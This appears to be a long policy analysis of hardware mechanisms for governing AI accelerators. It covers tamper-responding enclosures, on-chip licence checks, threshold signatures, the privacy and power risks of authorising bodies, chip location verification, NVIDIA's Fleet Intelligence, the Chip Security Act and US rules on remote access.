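A tamper-responding enclosure detects an attempt to open it and acts before the intruder reaches the chip. It might use a fine electrical mesh, sensors that measure changes in the casing, or radio waves whose reflections change when someone breaches the enclosure. Hardware security modules, which companies use to guard cryptographic keys, already delete their keys when they detect tampering.

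If the enclosure responded to tampering only by deleting the key that signs reports, the owner couldn't forge evidence, but the accelerator could still compute. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to delete a key that the chip needs to start, or damage the chip. The flexHEG enclosure erases the secrets of the accelerator and its guarantee processor when it detects tampering, and could also be designed to ruin the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the detector separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger this response remotely.

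Heat is a serious engineering problem. Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other small, low-power chips, whereas an AI accelerator uses hundreds of watts. The enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an intruder a way in. It also needs power to detect tampering, so an owner could try cutting the power before opening it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries, or even a continuous power supply during shipping. Another possibility is to derive the chip's key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change those variations and make the key unrecoverable, even without a battery.

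False alarms could be expensive. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Each might interrupt a training run, and if the response destroyed the chip, the owner would lose a tenth of its accelerators every year. Designers might therefore prefer a response that an authorised technician can reverse, but an attacker could look for weaknesses in the reset procedure.

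The size of the enclosure also affects repairs. A small enclosure around each accelerator leaves the rest of the server accessible, but the owner may have to discard the whole enclosed unit when one part inside it fails. An enclosure around a server or rack would be easier to add to existing equipment and would protect the connections between chips, but a technician would have to open it to replace a single faulty part.

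Enclosures of this kind have no established price. O'Gara and colleagues consider it plausible that security features would add only a small percentage to the cost of an already expensive chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design intended to resist attacks even by states. It expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but accepts that early versions may have to compromise on security.

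#### Thousands of locks in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the licence check over thousands of small security blocks, so that the chip doesn't need an enclosure. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip, and stops it when the block's allowance runs out. If an attacker bypassed only a few blocks, the rest would still make the chip's results wrong.

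In the main version, the chip stores only the authorising body's public key and no secrets. The manufacturer builds this key into the circuit of each block. Attacks that steal secret keys, like TEE.fail, therefore do not help an owner, who would have to disable the blocks without damaging the adjacent functions they control.

The benefit of having many blocks depends on how reliably the attacker can disable each one. If he had to disable all 1,000 blocks on a chip, and his attempts succeeded independently of one another, his odds of success would be as follows.

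| Chance of disabling one block without damage | Chance of unlocking the whole chip |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

An unreliable method would ruin almost every chip, but a precise and repeatable one could still work. A flaw that all the blocks shared would be worse, because the attacker could use the same attack on each one. The paper therefore recommends mixing several block designs that use different cryptographic methods. One design uses no cryptography and compares parts of a long secret that the chip shares with the authorising body. Monthly licences would gradually reveal that secret, and the paper estimates that after five years an attacker could guess a valid response in about a year. This design therefore makes sense only as a supplement to stronger blocks.

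The main adversary in the paper is a secret private project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which corresponds roughly to the covertly adversarial setting. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is the paper's more ambitious goal, because a state may have its own chip designers or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Even with careful security blocks, auditors would have to examine the chip's layout to make sure that no useful computation could bypass them, and take apart a sample of finished chips to check that the factory had followed the design. The private signing key also becomes a much more attractive target, because whoever steals it can unlock every chip that accepts it. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

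The off-switch would not affect cooling or ordinary server repairs, but a design error in the blocks could stop lawful owners from using their chips. The off-switch also cannot protect accelerators already on the market. Chipmakers would need years to design and manufacture a new generation, and it would take longer still to replace the old one. O'Gara and colleagues see one advantage in this regular replacement, because if attackers break the locks on one generation, the chipmaker can fix the flaw in the next and the attackers have to start again.

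## Who would issue authorisations, and how could that power be misused?

Whoever holds the authorising body's private key decides who may use an accelerator, however well the hardware resists tampering. The key holder could be a chipmaker, a national regulator, a cloud provider or a group of states, each with its own reasons to grant or refuse licences.

| Authorising body | Incentives | What it would learn | If a thief steals its key | If it refuses to sign |
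|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturer | Earns money by approving buyers, and could favour some customers | Which chips each customer runs | The thief can license any of its chips | Its customers stop, wherever they are |
| National regulator | Enforces national law, under political pressure | Owners, locations and stated purposes | The thief can license any chip under that regulator | Owners can appeal only if national law lets them |
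| Cloud provider | Earns money from tenants, and may compete with them | Tenants' identities, payments and usage | The thief can license that provider's chips | Tenants can look for another provider |
| Several states jointly | Each protects its own interests | Whatever the states agree to share | One stolen key may be useless | Depends on how many must sign |

A chipmaker could probably start issuing licences soonest, because it already has the factory records and update servers. But Petrie thinks it should probably not decide who gets a licence, since it might approve a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity. He would let it distribute licences that a regulator had signed.

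Chipmakers might also misuse the power commercially. NVIDIA sells some GPUs for gaming and others for data centres, and customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, in breach of its terms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al.) suggests that monitoring could help a chipmaker keep each product in its own market, and gives this as a reason for firms to adopt the technology. But customers might reasonably fear that chipmakers would use security licences as a pricing tool.

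A regulator does not sell chips, but it answers to a government that might want to deny authorisations to foreign rivals. A cloud provider's refusal does less harm if the customer can switch to another provider, but some of the largest providers also develop AI models, so they would be deciding whether their competitors could use AI accelerators.

The manufacturer keeps considerable power as long as it alone signs the firmware, whichever body signs the licences. The licence check is part of that firmware, so anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could remove it. Petrie adds that someone could persuade an employee to hide a backdoor in an official version. Sharing the licensing key among several regulators therefore helps little unless they must also approve firmware updates.

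### Two signatures out of three

To reduce the damage from a stolen key, Petrie suggests that several regulators, or a fraction such as two thirds of them, should have to sign each licence. The accelerator could store every regulator's public key and count the valid signatures. A threshold signature achieves the same result with a single public key.

Suppose the private key is the number 7, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. (A real key would be a number of about 256 bits.) The setup procedure picks a random number, here 4, and gives each of three regulators one point on the line

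*f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x*.

Regulator A receives *f*(1) = 11, B receives *f*(2) = 15, and C receives *f*(3) = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17. Two points determine a line, so any two regulators could work out the key, which is the line's value at zero. For example, A and B would calculate 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. One regulator alone would learn nothing about the key, because a single point fits every possible key.

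The regulators should never actually reconstruct the key, because whoever did so could then sign alone. Instead, each applies its share to the licence. In a common scheme called BLS, the licence is converted into a mathematical object *h*, and the full signature is *h*⁷. A computes *h*¹¹, B computes *h*¹⁵, and anyone can combine the two:

(*h*¹¹)² ÷ *h*¹⁵ = *h*⁷.

The accelerator checks the result against its one stored public key. It cannot tell which two regulators signed.

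Under this rule, no single regulator can approve a licence, or block one that the other two are willing to sign. If all three had to sign, each would have a veto. The last column below assumes that each regulator's signing service is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block a licence | Time without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
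| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | About 30 seconds a year |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | About 2.6 hours a year |
| All three | 3 | 1 | About 11 days a year |

The first two numbers in each row always add up to four, so making theft harder also makes obstruction easier.

If every state must sign a licence, any state can stop an owner's chips by refusing, but requiring every state to sign a new restriction lets any state protect users from it. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that a licence could need a signature from only one of several major states, while new rules would need signatures from all of them. However, a smuggler would then need to deceive only the most lenient state, and the state most tolerant of risk could hold up every new safety rule.

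States could also vote on new rules. *Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for enforcing signed rules on AI systems, compares this to a parliamentary majority. If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) Each major state would probably insist on having that many, since the others could otherwise pass a rule that slowed a chip or model used mainly by that state.

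Expiring rules create another opportunity for blackmail. If three blocs share control and two must agree to extend the current rules, two blocs could refuse to sign until the third met their demands. A bloc that had secretly unlocked its own chips would have even more to gain from a deadlock, because only the others' chips would stop when the rules expired.

### Privacy when the body must know the user

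O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless design could help governments increase surveillance and suppress lawful activity. CNAS argued in January 2024 that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. A TEE can attest to facts about a job, such as how much computation it used, without the user disclosing sensitive data.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, similarly suggests that privacy and verification may not conflict. A provider could run every request through approved access controls, safety filters and logging, and an auditor could check that software instead of reading users' conversations. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and does not necessarily represent MIRI's position.

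These arguments concern only the content of a job. The authorising body would still know who the user is, because it must decide whether to approve them. If it also asks for proof that a chip has used up its old licences before renewing them, as Petrie suggests, it can estimate how busy each chip is. A chip whose licence would last 6.8 days in continuous use, but is renewed only every 13.6 days, is probably idle half the time. A sudden rise in a company's renewals could reveal the start of a large training run, which its competitors would like to know about.

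The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) claims that checks on the chip could remove the need for central registries, geolocation and even inspections. That is plausible for a uniform rule, such as a limit on training compute, because the chip can apply it regardless of who owns it. The approach cannot work for a rule that bars particular companies. Even under uniform rules, Aarne and Petrie expect that some tracking of chips would be needed to catch tampering.

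Aarne and Petrie also argue that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an unlawful demand. But under a licensing scheme, a user that refused could lose its licence, so this protection depends on a court that can act quickly.

The authorising body could limit what it learns. With an anonymous credential, for example, a company can prove that it is on an approved list without showing which company it is. But if the body cannot tell companies apart, it will struggle to notice when a company keeps renewing licences for chips it has sold.

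### Political and commercial exclusion

An official who can refuse a licence to a smuggler can also refuse one to a political opponent or to a competitor of a favoured firm. The refusal might be hard to challenge if the official cited secret intelligence about the applicant.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* argues that governments could already exert similar control by allowing only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips and requiring them to monitor their customers. It recommends legal, and perhaps constitutional, limits on the rules that chips may enforce. The comparison is fair, but licensing enforced by the chips themselves would make such control much easier. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets a chip's rules could exert great power with very little effort.

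Uniform rules offer some protection against misuse because they apply to both friends and opponents. But they are a poor substitute for export licences, because export law often depends on who the buyer is.

### NVIDIA's argument against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA responded the following week with a blog post in English and Chinese. Its author was David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

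In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and that good security relies on several layers of protection. His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the US government access through stored copies of its keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and its backdoor undermined users' confidence. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

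Some of this criticism does not apply to the CNAS proposal. Reber objects to controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge, but an operating licence could be a published condition of sale. The Clipper comparison is also imperfect, because a thief with Clipper's stored keys could have read private messages, whereas a stolen licensing key could be used to authorise chips but not to decrypt anyone's data. Reber's argument about a single point of failure is more persuasive, because it applies even if everyone knows about the control.

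#### How an outage would spread

Under a licensing scheme, chips stop when their licences run out, so the issuer doesn't need to send a stop signal, which an owner could block. This also means that an attack on the signing service takes time to have an effect. If chips have 6.8-day licences that expire at evenly spread times, a 24-hour failure of the service will leave about 15 per cent of them idle by the end of the outage. If each chip also holds one spare licence, none will stop for the first 6.8 days.

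Someone who stole the signing key could cause a different kind of outage. In Petrie's design, a chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used. The thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number and put it on the distribution server. Any chip that loaded it would reject every genuine licence afterwards. Chips could guard against this by rejecting licences whose numbers jump too far ahead, but Petrie does not list such a check.

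Reber points out that hospital CT scanners use NVIDIA GPUs and that air-traffic radar systems depend on them. CNAS would apply the controls mainly to data-centre AI chips, which should leave out most such equipment. A hospital that rents computing from a cloud provider to analyse its scans could still be affected.

### Dependence on a foreign authority

TRT World reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator has also asked NVIDIA whether location-checking features could give the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA denies that they could. A US-controlled licensing scheme would justify part of the concern, since Washington could stop Chinese data centres by declining to renew their licences, but the regulator's questions are not evidence of a backdoor.

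Many other countries have little bargaining power. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. Gomes also cites data from the research group Epoch AI, according to which the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. CSIS warns that poorly calibrated chip-security laws could erode the trust that supports American dominance in semiconductors.

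CNAS replies that far-reaching export controls also risk alienating partner countries. Buyers would probably compare licensed chips with what they can get now. A country that cannot buy the chips at all may accept a licence requirement, but one that can buy them freely today would lose some independence.

Joint control would better address the objection. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, each made by a different bloc, which locks if their outputs disagree. If either bloc used a backdoor in its own processor, the other processor would expose it, but an ordinary fault in either could also stop the device. International inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips.

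### Control of a machine one has paid for

Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Critics of "trusted computing", an industry plan to put security chips in personal computers, made a similar argument two decades earlier. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He objected that the computer would contain keys hidden from its owner, and that software companies could use those keys to control which programs and documents the owner could open.

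Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in a 2003 FAQ that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to the suppliers of its software. He said that whoever ran the infrastructure would gain enormous power, which they could use to censor documents remotely or make it expensive for customers to switch to a competitor. He also noted that in military security, a "trusted" component is one that can break the security policy.

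Accelerator licensing fits their description closely, because the chip would enforce somebody else's decision against its owner. Supporters of licensing reply that it would affect few people. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, and Petrie notes that large companies own most of them. CNAS (2024) adds that such mechanisms can serve customers, citing Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that deters theft by allowing only legitimate operating systems to run.

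The small number of chips limits the practical harm, but Stallman's objection still applies in principle. It also applies to the Secure Enclave, because Apple, not the phone's owner, decides which operating systems are legitimate.

### Ordinary safeguards

An owner who loses a licence needs time to appeal before the machines stop. If licences last a week and an appeal takes a month, the owner could win the case after losing a month's work. The authorising body could keep issuing licences during the appeal, but a 30-day grace period would also give a front company with 10,000 accelerators another 300,000 chip-days. One compromise would be to grant the full grace period in disputes over paperwork and let a court shorten it when there was evidence of smuggling.

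An audit log should record every approval and refusal, with reasons. It should also record who signed, since a threshold signature does not show this. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is much harder to prove that the body did not approve something than to prove, with a signature, that it did. Proving that it did not would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key. Such proof would matter if one government promised others that it would not license chips it had reported missing. The full log would expose companies' computing use, so independent auditors should be able to read it without publishing it.

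For emergencies, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest permanently approving certain jobs, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using that model after its licence expired. But the chip would need a reliable way to recognise the job, which current accelerators lack. A simpler measure would be to give essential services a few sealed emergency licences and require them to explain each use afterwards.

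Published firmware would let outsiders check that the licensing code did only what the authorising body claimed. Owners could then use attestation to confirm that their chips were running that code. The hardware is harder to check, and Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. Even a published design can conceal a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. This would probably take longer than adapting a commercial product.

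## What have chipmakers and governments adopted so far?

By early December 2026, NVIDIA was offering software that can check a GPU's identity and estimate its location. A US rule had begun to restrict who may rent large numbers of advanced accelerators abroad, and Congress was close to requiring a way to detect diverted chips. None of these measures prevents an accelerator from running for whoever has it.

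The checks in the table are separate because a genuine GPU in an approved building can still be working for a prohibited company.

| Question | How to check | Position in December 2026 | Effect on the chip if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware? | Attestation | Available on NVIDIA's recent GPUs | None |
| Where is it? | Timed replies, inspections or owners' declarations | Mostly optional, but NVIDIA and Congress both plan requirements | None |
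| Which company is using it? | The data centre checks its customers | A US rule has covered large rentals since 19 November | None |
| May it run? | The chip checks an operating licence | One congressman plans a bill | The chip would not start |

### Measuring distance with a timed reply

A trusted server in a known place can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing the chip's signed reply to a random number. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls these landmark servers. GPS would be a poor substitute, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

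Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* in kilometres can be at most

*d* = 300,000 × *t* ÷ 2,

or 150 kilometres for each millisecond.

Suppose a firm exports accelerators to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is across the strait in Singapore. If one of the chips replies in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds. The fast reply rules out Shenzhen, but the chip could be in Singapore or part of Indonesia rather than Johor.

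If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres from the server, a range that covers both Johor and much of China. The chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Johor and delayed by a congested network or slow signing. A signing time of 10 milliseconds would add 1,500 kilometres to the limit. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay. Servers in other cities can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. If every reply is slow, someone has to check the chip's location in person.

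The test is more demanding near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China.

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but the reply cannot travel faster than light. The owner could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and keeping a copy near the landmark server, or by disconnecting the chip. A missing reply gives the authorities reason to question the buyer, but it doesn't show where the chip went.

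The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that a global system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. That totals $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS researchers also suggested the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used existing Google Cloud servers, so the real cost might be lower.

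Some owners may want location checks for their own reasons, such as preventing theft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its TPUs across its data centres for this purpose.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced data-centre monitoring software that it now calls Fleet Intelligence. The company described it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and repeated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

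Most of its functions are for maintenance, such as finding overheated GPUs and failing parts. It also checks each GPU's firmware daily or on demand, using the same Remote Attestation Service as confidential computing, according to an NVIDIA technical post. The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server to collect evidence from its GPUs, and a dashboard shows whether each GPU passed or failed.

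The agent can read data but cannot change the server's configuration, so a GPU that fails the check keeps running.

Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can therefore monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, but cannot cryptographically confirm their identity. The $160 million smuggling case that Gomes cites involved these two models. According to NVIDIA's installation notes, this form of attestation applies only to systems that are not in confidential mode.

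#### How it estimates location

NVIDIA has published much less about this function. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide says the estimate is about as accurate as IP geolocation, which infers a computer's location from its internet address. IP geolocation usually identifies the right country but often gets the city wrong.

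NVIDIA's technical post explains the integrity check but not how the location estimate works. The delay in a timed reply limits how far away the GPU can be only if the GPU itself signs the reply. If the agent replies on the GPU's behalf, the delay shows only where the agent is running, so an owner could use a server in Malaysia to reply for GPUs in China.

#### From optional to compulsory

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. They would use the software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. NVIDIA also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there.

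NVIDIA had apparently begun moving in this direction a few weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.

NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small number compared with the fleets it might one day have to cover. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives more than 100,000 H100s as typical for a single frontier developer, and NVIDIA's cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA's figure for the software may include Hopper GPUs, which the software monitors without attestation. TecnoAndroid points out that the figure measures how widely customers use the software, not how well it prevents diversion.

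The announcement gave no starting date or exact method for checking location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties. NVIDIA's strongest leverage is presumably future supply. A neocloud that wants next year's GPUs has good reason to install the agent, but a front company that already has its chips and plans to disappear does not.

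### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and on 15 May a bipartisan group of eight members introduced a version in the House of Representatives, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill gave companies 180 days after enactment to comply. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

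The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

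The bill defines the mechanism broadly. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. Infobae, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three options:

- inspections of the buyer's premises
- sworn statements from companies
- a "ping" system, in which the chip signals its location when it comes online.

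The Commerce Department would choose among them. It could therefore comply with the law without using any cryptography at all.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the inspection date can move GPUs into or out of the building beforehand.

#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025, it and other trade bodies wrote to the House committee, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

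Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill would require, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm it. Foster has an interest in the bill, but NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible, at least for identifying which country a chip is in.

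The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says that NVIDIA has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also criticises the trade bodies for wanting proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress requires it, since nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it first. A demonstration on a few H100s with cooperative owners is weak evidence that the system would work against an owner who is trying to deceive it. But the revised text requires only methods that are already feasible and accepts ordinary audits, so the infeasibility objection is weaker against it than against a compulsory ping.

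In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that a ping system would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review report. MIT Technology Review also considers it the hardest to evade. The lower cost would make sense for large fleets, because a server can test thousands of chips a day while an inspector has to travel to each site.

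According to Transformer, the bill's critics also worry that compulsory tracking could push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips were still well behind. The concern has some basis, since the Chinese government summoned NVIDIA in 2025 and Taipei Times (2025) linked the summons to the American tracking proposals.

#### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October 2026. Negotiators then had to agree on a final text.

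On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a legislative package. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. They said that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the bills had changed little, and they expected the final text within days. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

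The bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It would not let anyone switch those chips off. According to CSIS, an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left stronger measures, such as throttling, to a feasibility study.

### New rules on renting computing power

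Even a perfect check of a chip's location would not detect someone renting it remotely from another country. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that earlier US export rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting capacity in data centres outside China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an export licence (a legal permit, not a message to the chip) for advanced chips bound for certain data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement applies if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

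The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, the agency multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the limit corresponds to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

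At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The limit therefore allows substantial work but makes it slow to train a very large model at one site. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count as one. A company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, as long as it kept the jobs separate.

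#### What data centres have to check

The rule can apply to chips that are already in use. A foreign data centre that begins to provide the restricted amount of computing after receiving its chips needs authorisation from the agency. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

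Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

This resembles the arrangement in which a cloud provider vouches for its tenants, and it is also vulnerable to front companies and subletting. Fleet Intelligence would not help much, because it can report that a GPU is still in Johor without identifying the customer whose job it is running.

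The rule also requires export licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except between preapproved entities. These requirements replace the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the agency never enforced.

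Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country would require data centres to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could compare those reports with American export records. A data centre that declared 10,000 GPUs but used only enough power for 2,000 would be worth inspecting, although the other GPUs might just be idle.

#### Congress and the rule's legal basis

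The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. NVIDIA says it is applying the November rule worldwide and supports legislation to authorise it.

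### Foster's plan for operating licences

In 2025 Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules that would require tracking of chips after their sale and stop chips from booting if they lacked a proper licence under the export controls. The Chip Security Act covers tracking but not the boot restriction.

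He now plans to introduce the other part as a separate bill in 2027. According to Infobae, the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. Of these American proposals, this one is the closest to the operating licences that CNAS, RAND and Petrie have described. Unlike the current bill, it would stop a diverted chip from working.

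Under the plan as reported, Foster would still have to decide who signs the licences, how long they last, whether a chip that loses its licence stops or merely slows down, and whether the bill covers GPUs already in use.

The bill would probably also meet stronger objections than the Chip Security Act has. The semiconductor industry opposed a requirement to locate chips, and NVIDIA argues publicly that its GPUs should never contain a kill switch. NVIDIA could accept Fleet Intelligence without changing that position, because the read-only agent a customer can install gives no one the power to stop the customer's GPUs.
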